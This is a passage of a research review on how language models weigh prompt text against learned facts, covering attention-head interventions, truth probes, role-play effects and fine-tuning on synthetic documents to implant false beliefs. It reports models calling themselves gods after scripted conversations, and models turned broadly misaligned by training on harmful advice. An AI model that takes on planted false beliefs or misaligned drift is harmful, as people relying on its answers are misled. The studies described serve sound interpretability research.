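|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
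| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the paragraph was present, two of the four heads had supported the text's answer. Fouilhé and colleagues take this to mean that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

Removing several useful heads at once also gave uneven results. With the paragraph in the prompt, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. A head's effect depends on the residual stream it receives, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

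Li, Chen and Tong call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that a single head can contribute to both answers. They show how it could arise with a toy model that has two layers and one head in each. The model has to do two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject, and the other is to repeat whatever word followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. A single head in the second layer can do both. When the two tasks conflict, the model gives the learned answer if:

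> exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

In the Eiffel Tower example, C₁ is how strongly the head attends to "Rome", and C₃ is how much it raises the score of a word it copies. C₂ is how strongly it attends to "Eiffel Tower", and C₄ is how much it raises the score of the learned answer. The exponentials appear because attention uses them to turn raw strengths into weights. The head's output contains both terms whichever is larger, so in this model "Paris" still has a score when "Rome" wins. A real model is far more complicated, and the proof that training can produce such a head relies on further simplifications.

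The toy model also shows why removing heads can backfire. When both heads are intact and copying dominates, both seem to support the text. Once the first head is removed, the second switches from copying to recalling the learned fact, so removing both loses the learned answer.

A method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", avoids this problem. It uses four examples to choose a few heads, often about five, whose outputs, when scaled up or down, shift the model towards the learned answer in all three conditions. The model runs once normally while JuICE saves those heads' outputs, then runs again with scaled copies of them added. Because the saved outputs come from an unaltered run, changes to early heads can't affect them.

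The table gives the average share of correct real-world answers over six kinds of facts, including capitals, athletes' sports and authors of books.

| Model | No contradiction | Contradicting paragraph | Contradicting paragraph, with JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 0.2% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 83.0% |

After reading a paragraph that argued for a falsehood, the models almost never gave the real answer. When a few attention heads were adjusted, they gave it about as often as they did without the paragraph. Telling them to rely on memory rather than the paragraph raised accuracy only to 10.5% for Gemma-2b and 19.8% for LLaMA2-7B.

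### What does a recovered answer prove?

If an intervention brings back "Paris", the argument goes, the story can't have erased it. JuICE is strong evidence for this because it adjusts the model with only a handful of scaling factors. Scaling attention heads chosen using only facts about capital cities also helped the models name athletes' sports and companies' founders. The scaling factors can't contain all those answers, so the answers must have come from the model.

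But this shows less than it seems to, because a prompt can't change the weights anyway. It's unclear whether "Paris" was present in the activations while the model was answering "Rome", because the intervention itself could have caused the model to retrieve it. Pruning the heads that copy "Rome" changes the input to later layers, which may then look up "Paris" when they otherwise wouldn't have. The second head in the toy model does this.

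Interventions in late layers are more informative because they leave the model less opportunity to retrieve the learned fact afterward. The two heads in GPT-2 small are in its last two layers, and only one feed-forward block follows the later head. If lowering the score for "Rome" there puts "Paris" ahead, "Paris" probably already had most of its score. This is good evidence that the model had retrieved both answers, though it comes from a very small model and a comparison between only two words.

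The models' behaviour gives some indirect evidence that the learned fact survives. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that, for several types of task, contradictions between a passage and learned knowledge impair performance both when the task calls only for the passage and when it calls only for learned knowledge. Each source therefore seems to affect answers that should depend on the other, although this doesn't show that both answers are present in any particular case.

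### A switch between the text and memory

A model might also select between the text and its learned knowledge before it retrieves an answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts that contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the text or to use only the text. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After extra training on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this 95% of the time.

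They then compared runs that differed only in the instruction and looked for a single direction in the residual stream that carried the difference. They found one at the last token after layer 16. A vector has one number for its position along a given direction, and changing that number leaves everything at right angles to it the same:

> new activation = (I − P) · old activation + c · u

Here u is the direction, P picks out the part of the activation that lies along it, I leaves the activation as it is, and c is the new value. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set c themselves. The model followed the text when c was +6 and what it had learned when c was −6. It gave the right answer at both settings for 83% of prompts.

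One number can't specify London for one question and Rome for another, so its effect must depend on information elsewhere in the model. Both answers must also still be available after layer 16, either in the activations or through later retrieval. The direction also worked on the model without the extra training, which scored 73%. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without worked examples but did well with ten. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

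The order of events across the layers is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model retrieves both answers and they then compete. Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one source to the other. But when the patch switched it to the text, the text's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers then retrieve the answer from that source. In that case, a model following the story might never bring "Paris" to the last token, leaving the learned fact intact but unused.

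The difference may come from the prompts. An explicit instruction specifies in advance which source the model should use. If the prompt contradicts a learned fact without such an instruction, the model may retrieve both answers and output the stronger one. The two accounts also come from different models, so it isn't clear whether the prompts or the models matter more.

For fiction, the phrase "in the story" could work like an instruction to use the text, and "in reality" like an instruction to ignore it. But to track a story, a model needs both the text and what it has learned. If the switch turned off everything the model had learned, it couldn't infer that a tower in Rome is in Italy. Minder and colleagues found that their direction worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when the text supplied only one step of the reasoning.

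### When the text doesn't reach the character

These experiments mostly concern the last token, where the model produces its answer. A story could also change the activations at the name of the tower or a character. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, found that text often fails to change the activations there as it should. In one example, GPT-J describes Anita as a nurse after a passage about her law office.

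They gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography, with only a first name, and had it rank 28 occupations. It put the right one first in 55% of cases. They then trained a method called REMEDI to edit the activation at the person's name:

> new activation = h(entity) + W · h(attribute) + b

In this formula, h(entity) is the model's activation at the name, and h(attribute) is the average of its activations over the sentence about the person. Training sets W and b so that the model continues the text correctly after the edit. The edit raised accuracy to 71% using only the sentence already in the prompt, so in the cases it fixed, the model had represented enough about the occupation but hadn't used it in its answer. In a story, a model could similarly read that Mara is a locksmith and still describe her as a teacher.

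Hernandez and colleagues also used REMEDI for facts that contradict learned ones. When the prompt stated the false fact, GPT-J gave it a higher probability than the real one 80.2% of the time. When they left out the statement and edited the entity's activation instead, the figure was 98.2%. They had also trained these edits to make the old answer less likely, so the edits were meant to overwrite the learned fact.

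The overwriting had side effects. When the prompt said that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera, GPT-J still described him as a mathematician. When Hernandez and colleagues edited the activation instead, it described him as an opera composer born in Venice. They also measured how similar the model's descriptions of an entity were before and after each change. The similarity score was 40.5 when the prompt stated the new fact and 24.8 when they edited the activation, so less of the original description remained after the edit.

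On Lewis's account, a story in which Euler writes operas gives no reason to move his birthplace from Switzerland to Italy. By moving it, the edit in effect over-applied the premise. The text disturbed such facts less, which suggests that GPT-J doesn't normally write a contrary fact into an entity as thoroughly as REMEDI does. But part of the difference comes from cases where the model ignored the text.

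REMEDI can also work as a probe. After the model reads that London Bridge is in Arizona, the probe compares the activation at "London Bridge" with the encodings of "is located in Arizona" and "is located in London". If the activation is closer to the London encoding, the probe predicts that the model will ignore the text. These predictions were only slightly informative. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction, they scored 0.24, while a classifier trained directly on the model's errors scored 0.93.

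The low score could mean that the probe is poor, or that a model often answers from the text without storing the new fact at the entity's name. For example, the name might carry only a binding vector, and attention heads might fetch "Arizona" when needed. The activation at the bridge's name could then still favour London while the model correctly answers "Arizona".

### From false statements to fiction

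Most of these prompts contain a short false statement with no sign that it belongs to a story. The attention heads that resist an apparent mistake may behave differently when a narrator is inventing a world. Two of Li, Chen and Tong's four heads reversed their effect when the prompt was lengthened from a line to a paragraph, even though both versions made the same kind of false claim. A novel differs from either version much more than they differ from each other, so this is a serious concern.

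A long story could also weaken learned answers even if it contradicts nothing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which six language models disregarded their learned answers in over 60% of cases after reading a passage, even when the passage was irrelevant. If "Paris" became hard to detect after twenty pages about Mara, an experimenter would need to compare those pages with an equally long story that never mentioned the tower.

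The age and size of the models also matter. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, and none of the models in these experiments has more than 13 billion. A current model that reasons in writing before it answers might write that the tower is really in Paris but is in Rome in this story. It could then copy either city from that text instead of recalling it, as GPT-2 XL did when given both a true and a false statement.

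An experimenter could test fiction more directly by following the same story with one of two questions, either where the tower is in the story or where it is in reality. The experimenter would then compare the scores for "Paris" and an unrelated city, such as "Madrid", at each layer. If "Paris" rose well above "Madrid" even when the model answered "Rome", the model would have retrieved the learned fact without using it as the answer. If "Paris" rose above "Madrid" only after the question about reality, the model would probably be selecting between the story and its learned knowledge before retrieving a fact from either.

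## Does reading a story change what the model treats as true of the real world?

Suppose a user gives a model the story of Mara's key and then asks where the Eiffel Tower is, without saying whether the question is about the story or the real world. The model can still retrieve "Paris" from its weights, but the story has influenced its activations, which might now represent "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" the way they normally represent true statements.

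Researchers test whether a story changes what a model treats as true by using truth probes, which they train on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. These probes work because the activations for true and false statements tend to fall on opposite sides of a boundary, even when the statements concern unrelated subjects. A truth probe's score therefore measures how closely a whole statement resembles the true statements in the probe's training data, rather than the presence of a particular answer such as "Paris" or "Rome".

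### A score for factual answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth probe's output over the course of conversations and stories, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They supplied both answers to each question in turn, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained the probe to predict whether that answer was factual. Supplying both answers let them measure how the model represents an answer it wouldn't have given.

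They summarized the results in a margin score:

> margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, which is higher when the answer looks factual, and the sum is over all the questions in a set. A large positive margin means the probe cleanly separates true answers from false ones, while a negative margin means the false answers score as more factual than the true ones.

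The first probe worked well until the prompt announced that today was opposite day and gave two examples of reversed answers, after which the margin became negative. That prompt does not change facts such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, so the probe had probably picked up which answer the model should give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by the facts. They used this more robust probe in all their later experiments.

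### After a conversation and after a story

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed to Gemma two conversations in which another system had written the model's turns. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions describe as centres of energy in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

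The model's answers changed too. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The second row shows that the change spread beyond the topic of the conversation. A model that has just called itself a god answers questions such as "Are you a large language model?" less reliably, even though they aren't about chakras. General facts were unaffected because neither conversation involved them. By analogy, Mara's story would be unlikely to affect what a model says about sound in space. Any effect would appear first in answers about the tower, then perhaps in answers about Paris and Rome.

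The change could also be quick. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Gemma's own conversation about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing at that moment, but its underlying knowledge does not.

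They then tested two science-fiction stories. In each test, a user asked for a story, and the model's turn contained one that the researchers had prepared with another model. The first story, about a civilization inside the sun, hardly changed the margin. The second, about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious, shifted it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Both stories were in the model's own turn, so a text doesn't reverse the margin merely because the model appears to have written it.

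The most direct evidence available that a model can process a fiction without representing it as fact comes from two stories, which differ from the conversations in several ways. A narrator tells the story, while in the conversations the model makes the claims in its own voice. The request for science fiction also makes it clear that what follows is invented. And nobody in a story argues over several turns for a civilization inside the sun, as the model does for chakras. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results.

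The probe also doesn't show what causes the changes. It reads the activations after an answer is already in place, so it doesn't show that they determine which answer the model gives. Model size seems to matter, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but Lampinen and colleagues could not repeat the experiments with conversations on it because it answered the questions about consciousness at close to chance even with an empty prompt.

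### True in which world?

A reversed margin does not by itself show that the model's belief about reality has changed. After the chakras conversation, a user who asks about chakras may well be continuing the game, in which case the right answer is the one that fits the game. The questions did not specify which world they were about. Minder and colleagues found that an instruction can switch a model between the text it is given and its learned knowledge, so without such an instruction the model has to infer from the conversation which to use.

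Earlier work suggested that truth probes measure truth relative to the text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested these probes on pairs of related sentences, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one set, the prompt describes a picture the model can't see, such as one of four children playing in some water. The probe then scores the statement that the children are wet. No learned fact could settle whether these children are wet, so the score has to come from the text.

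A model could take the first sentence as true because the text asserts it, or it could rely on its own estimate of whether the sentence is true. To separate these possibilities, some prompts labelled the first sentence "correct" and others labelled it "incorrect". Changing the label should change the model's assessment of the second sentence only if the model goes by what the text asserts. The probes generally responded to the text, but they also responded to unrelated sentences and strings of random characters, which should have made no difference. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data.

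If a truth probe's score changes after a story, the probe may be detecting that the text asserts something, or only that there is more text. Moving the first sentence's activations along the probe's direction also changed the second sentence's score. This suggests that models use the direction when they draw conclusions from a text, which they would also need to do within a story.

None of this shows whether truth in a story has its own representation. Lampinen and colleagues found that answers about reality kept their places after a story, but they did not ask what was true in the story. A simple extension would use Lewis's prefix. "In Mara's story, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is true of the real world, because it is a fact about a text, even though "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false. A model could represent both sentences correctly using a single direction, or it might have separate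 directions for the two kinds of truth. Schouten and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that points towards separate directions. In short stories, linear probes could decode whether a belief was right from the main character's point of view and, separately, from an omniscient one. However, both are points of view on the story rather than on the real world.

### Playing someone from the past

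A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also comes to represent such claims as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five general types of person from past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and other false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have believed included one that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, a truth probe that tracks only present-day facts should give both kinds similar scores.

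A prompt describing the character made Llama identify itself as that person every time, but it had much less effect on the probe's scores. For all 15 characters, the prompt raised the scores of statements the character would have believed relative to those the character would have rejected, but the probe still classified both kinds as false. The prompt also did not lower the scores of true statements that the character would have denied. This suggests that a model playing Aristotle would still represent the Earth as orbiting the Sun while denying that it does.

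Further training changed the probe's scores more, and the size of the change depended on the kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores of statements the character would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. These statements already scored 0.38 before the training, presumably because old scientific errors sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. A more thorough method, designed to instil a character's outlook, raised the scores by 0.124. In models that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, the scores of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities shifted by 0.28.

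Sturgeon and colleagues also challenged the models on claims they had made in character. The Llama models trained on 300 answers defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements from the same era. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so dropping the role does not fully explain the withdrawals. The probe's score for a statement weakly predicted whether a model would defend it.

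Playing Darwin changes little, while a conversation about chakras reverses the margin. One likely reason is that the conversations contain the claims that the questions later test, and put them in the model's own turns. The description of Darwin never mentions the aether, so the model has to infer what Darwin would have thought about it. The facts also differ. The Earth's orbit is very well documented, while what counts as the factual answer to a question about a model's experiences depends partly on the researchers' judgement. How the measurement is taken seems to matter less, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether the statement was in the user's turn or the model's.

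### When the character shouldn't know the answer

Speaking as a character can also make a model get facts wrong that nobody in the conversation has disputed. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about US presidents. A model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, shouldn't be able to name the 41st president. Without a role, all four models answered every question correctly.

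When playing a character, the models mostly answered questions about events after the character's death. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of these questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 9.6%, while Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano hardly ever declined. Some replies both declined and answered. For example, Llama, playing Marie Curie, said that she didn't know who the 46th president was but that her husband had just told her it was Joe Biden. The models' willingness to answer also changed gradually around the year of death, which suggests that they had no sharp boundary between what the character could and couldn't know.

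On the questions the models did answer, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 92%, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano lost about as much. This is the more important result for a learned fact. Accuracy also fell when the models played living people, so a clash with the character's death can't fully explain the drop.

Bai and colleagues looked for a cause in the activations by training a probe to predict the year of an event. For Llama, the probe's typical error rose from 2.6 years without a role to 10.8 years with one. The role seemed to shift the model's timeline, since the predicted order of events stayed almost the same. Another probe, which predicted whether the character was alive or dead, was almost always right without a role and right about 85% of the time with one.

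They concluded that the shifted timeline explains the wrong answers. This is plausible for the questions about presidents, but it fits less well with their other test, which asked whether a work of art came out in a given year. Llama's accuracy on that test fell from 85.0% to 38.6% when it answered in character, while the probe's typical error for such works rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. Such a small increase can hardly explain the drop in accuracy. Perhaps the model was answering as the character would, and said "no" about works that appeared after the character's death. The benchmark would count that as an error even though the model still had the right date.

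A stricter prompt, which gave the year of death and told the model to check it against the question, raised Llama's refusal rate on questions about later events by 75.5 percentage points. But accuracy on the questions it answered fell by a further 6.5 points. An author who asks a model to stay strictly in character may therefore get a more convincing character but less reliable facts, including ones the character should know.

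### Words that leak without any belief

A story can also change answers about the real world just by containing certain words. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, even when it is irrelevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, using questions such as which continent Greece is in. Before each question, they put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion".

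In every case, the word that had appeared earlier in the prompt became more likely as an answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the prompt could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For an answer about Greece, the statement that Japan is in Africa raised the probability of "Africa" more than the statement that Japan is in Asia raised the probability of "Asia", although neither statement mentions Greece.

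The prompt here never contradicts the answer to the question, so this effect differs from the conflict between memory and text in the earlier experiments. Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by training an on-off switch for each head. In Llama-3.1-8B, 36 of the 1,024 heads accounted for most of the effect on questions about capital cities. Adding a sentence before the question moved the distracting word's average rank from 1,757th to 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back to 1,290th. Switching off these capital-city heads did little damage to the model's other abilities. Other kinds of fact depended on different sets of heads, making up between 3% and 11% of the total.

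In one of their examples, the prompt states that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asks for the capital of Nigeria. The model still ranked the correct answer, Abuja, first, but it ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth, even though "Berlin" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model seems to have retrieved the real capital of Germany while reading a sentence that contradicted it, and this seems to have affected how it ranked answers to an unrelated question.

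Entrainment by itself rarely changes the model's answer. In the test on capitals, the correct city ranked first on average with or without the distracting sentence. The effect is more of a problem for experimenters, because if "Rome" becomes a more likely answer to a question about the real tower after Mara's story, the cause may be only that the story contains the word. A fair comparison would use a story of the same length in which Mara writes a postcard to a friend in Rome and the tower stays in Paris. Only an increase larger than the one after the postcard story would be evidence that the claim about the tower had leaked. Lampinen and colleagues' results don't have this weakness, because their questions are answered "yes" or "no" and each answer is correct equally often.

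### An unmodified model registers a false statement

Truth probes are trained on sets of true and false statements, and they may learn to detect something other than truth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of doubt without training a classifier on truth. They placed a statement in a labelled field at the start of the prompt and examined the activations of Qwen3-8B with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens applies a fitted linear map that estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the final layer, then converts the result into scores for words.

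At each position, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring words and counted how many were on a list of words that express falsity. The list had 15 English words, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese words, because Qwen's activations often point to Chinese words. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36 layers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | False statement | True statement |
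|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training to accept statements in the field | 0.013 | 0.010 |

These counts come from the end of the labelled field, before any question appears, so the unmodified model registers the statement as false as soon as it has read it. For a separate set of simple false statements, the count was 1.46 inside the field and 1.74 without it, so the label did not cause the model to register them as false.

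Further training removed the signal almost completely for statements in the field. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model to check whether training had only changed how the model represents falsity, in a way that a lens fitted to the original model could not detect. The results were the same. The trained models still produced some falsity words for false statements outside the field, about 0.3 on average, but this signal was much weaker than the original model's.

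The models' behaviour supported the same conclusion. After a user rebutted the false statement twice, the unmodified model still maintained it in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained models in about half. When the unmodified model went along with a false statement, it nearly always mentioned that the statement came from the prompt. The trained models could still label most names as real or fictional, so the training did not make them confuse fact and fiction in general.

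A story differs from a bare false statement, however. A model reading that the tower stands in Rome might treat the claim as a mistake or as an invention. The word list can't distinguish the two, because it includes terms for "fake" and "myth" but was not designed to detect fiction. An experimenter could apply the same lens to Mara's story with a second list of words such as "fictional", "story" and "imaginary". If words from the second list appeared and words from the first did not, the model would be marking the claim as invented instead of mistaken. Sutradhar and Roger mention that models act on false facts more readily when a narrative presents them, which hints that the form of the text matters.

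### A fictional frame or a character's voice?

Reading nonfiction can shift a model's stated opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 80,000 words of political writing and asked the same survey questions before and after. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. In a separate test on moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases after debating another model and in 72.7% after another model tried to persuade it.

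GPT-5's changes were much larger after debate than after reading, just as conversations moved Gemma's margin more than stories did. But the two tests covered different topics, and the gap was far smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, at 18.4% after reading and 24.9% after debate. Geng and colleagues measured only what the models said and did, and political opinions have no correct answers to use with a truth probe.

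A story might leave the model's learned facts unchanged because it is openly fiction, or because the model narrates it instead of speaking as someone who believes it. The table lists the relevant experiments.

| What the prompt contains | Who makes the false claims? | Is the pretence explicit? | Effect inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requested science-fiction story (Lampinen and colleagues) | A narrator | Yes | Little change |
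| A conversation about chakras or consciousness (Lampinen and colleagues) | The model, as itself | No | False answers on the topic score as factual |
| Instructions to play a historical figure (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Nobody, but the character implies them | Yes | Small shift, with false beliefs still on the false side |
| A false statement in a labelled field (Sutradhar and Roger) | The prompt | No | The model registers it as false |

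In the third row, the model took on the character completely but its truth representations barely moved, which is evidence that speaking in a character's voice isn't enough to reverse them. The last row suggests that a fictional frame isn't necessary to protect learned facts either, at least for a single sentence. The reversals appeared only where the model had made the particular claims as itself, over several turns, with nothing to mark them as pretence. So the explicit frame probably protects learned facts, but mainly when the model would otherwise be speaking for itself.

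A behavioural study gives another reason not to put too much weight on who is speaking. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) measures how often a character's line gives away something the character couldn't have perceived or understood, such as the location of a wallet that was discussed only in a language the character doesn't know. The leak was 82 and 87 percentage points in the two main conditions when the model played the character, and only six points lower, at 76 and 81, when the model wrote the same line in the role of the scene's author. The leaked information comes from the story, not the real world, but the result shows that writing as the author doesn't automatically keep different people's knowledge apart.

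The table has no case where a model, in an openly fictional scene, speaks as a character who asserts the contrary fact outright. An experimenter could test this with four versions of the tower story. In two, a narrator would put the tower in Rome, and in the other two, the model would play Mara and describe it from her bench. One version of each pair would open by announcing a work of fiction, and the other wouldn't. After each version, the experimenter would ask an ordinary question about the tower and compute the margin. If the margin reversed in both of Mara's versions, speaking as a character would be the cause. If it reversed only in the two unannounced versions, the fictional frame would be what prevented the reversal in the others.

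## How are facts about well-known fictional universes stored?

Canon facts, such as Hogwarts being a school of magic, are stored in the same weights as facts about real schools such as Eton. Learning a canon fact could therefore have distorted or displaced a real-world fact during training. Alternatively, the model could store both and link the canon fact to a book or film, similar to the marker that Gander and colleagues proposed for human memory.

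### Telling Hogwarts from Eton

Models can label famous fiction almost perfectly when asked. Sutradhar and Roger measured this in Qwen3-8B to check whether training it on false facts had damaged its sense of what is real. Following a test by Nutter and colleagues, they asked whether a named thing was real or fictional, supplied the start of the answer ("It is"), and compared the probabilities of two possible next words:

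> p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

The comparison used 24 famous fictional names, each matched with a real name of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton and Gotham with Baltimore. The model's separation score is its average p(real) for the real names minus its average p(real) for the fictional names, so a perfect score is 1. The unmodified model scored 0.992.

In some pairs, the fictional character and the real person are hard to tell apart by topic alone. Darth Vader was paired with Alec Guinness, who acted in *Star Wars*, and Sherlock Holmes was paired with Arthur Conan Doyle. A model that labelled everything connected with a fictional universe as fictional would get the actor and the author wrong.

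Sutradhar and Roger also made up 24 names that could not have appeared in the model's training data, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and matched them with real things such as olivine and the Irrawaddy. The table shows the average p(real) for both kinds of fictional name, before and after two kinds of training. For the real names, p(real) stayed between 0.946 and 0.994.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Famous fiction | Made-up names |
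|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| After training on documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| After training to accept facts in a labelled field | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The unmodified model treats unknown names like orrenite and famous fictional names like Hogwarts alike, but it can't be doing so for the same reason. Orrenite wasn't in its training data, so it must be relying on the name's unfamiliarity or sound. Hogwarts is far more familiar to it than many real schools, so it must have learned something about Hogwarts in particular. The training results support this distinction, because training on documents that presented one false fact as true made the model much more likely to accept unknown names as real but barely changed how it treated famous ones.

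The test is easy, partly because the question offers "fictional" as an answer and a few names give the answer away, such as "InGen, the company from Jurassic Park". More importantly, nearly all the fictional names exist only in fiction, so the model can label the name as fictional. That wouldn't work for King's Cross, a real London station where, in the Harry Potter books, a train to Hogwarts leaves from platform nine and three-quarters. The model would have to label the claim about the platform as fictional but still treat the station as real. This is the closest that canon comes to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and a list of names like Hogwarts can't test how a model handles it.

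### Canon facts next to real ones

A model could label Hogwarts correctly and still become less sure about real places after reading about fictional ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They put 100 statements in the prompt, then asked the model to label a true statement, such as that the city of Surat is in India, as true, false or neither. They counted the true statements that each model accepted without the extra text but not with it.

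In one condition, the 100 statements were about fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. In two others, they were about places the researchers had made up, such as Norminsk. The made-up names imitated the letter patterns of either the real or the fictional names, so that odd spelling alone wouldn't explain a difference between conditions.

After the statements about fictional places, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the facts about real cities that it had previously accepted. After the statements about made-up places, the figure was 51% or 53%, depending on which letter patterns the names imitated. For definitions of words, the figures were 34% after fiction, and 49% or 67% after made-up words. The pattern was weaker for statements about medicines.

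Some of the fictional statements were wrong about their own universe. When Dies and colleagues used only the accurate ones, the median model withdrew 17% of the city facts instead of 27%. That fits the idea that a model can more easily keep a statement from affecting other facts if it can link the statement to a familiar source, as it can with Bikini Bottom, which comes from a cartoon, but not with Norminsk.

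However, a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a fact. "Neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal, and a hundred sentences about nonexistent places make that answer seem more appropriate for any statement that follows. The figure for fiction is also large enough to show that recognizing a universe only partly protects against withdrawals.

Dies and colleagues also retrained a truth probe on the model's activations, with the fictional statements counted as true, and checked what share of real facts it no longer classified as true. The share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for definitions. We can infer little from this about whether the model itself distinguishes the fictional statements from real facts, since a probe can learn to put two groups of statements on the same side of a boundary even if their activations are far from each other.

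### Training a model on a false world

Neither study shows how a model learns to treat one text as fiction and another as fact, because both start with models that have already learned the difference. Researchers can observe this learning by further training a model on a claim that was absent from its earlier training data. They usually do this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them.

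Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then generated 40,000 documents set in that world and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One of the claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. After training, the model used this temperature when estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, and defended it in a debate against another model. When the original model was asked to pretend that a claim was true, it gave similar answers to direct questions, but it stopped answering as if the claim were true when the prompt also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

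With no story in the prompt, truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, which looks like overwriting. But in one transcript from a version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake claim, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice before it chose 450°F. The training seems to have changed which temperature the model gives as correct without removing the original one.

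Models adopted claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A model should treat fictional canon in roughly the same way: it should be able to reason with the rules of magic at Hogwarts and still identify magic as fictional.

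Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the activations distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes caught most of the false claims. They missed the most plausible ones, which concerned events after the model's training data ended, as well as three of the five about events shortly before then.

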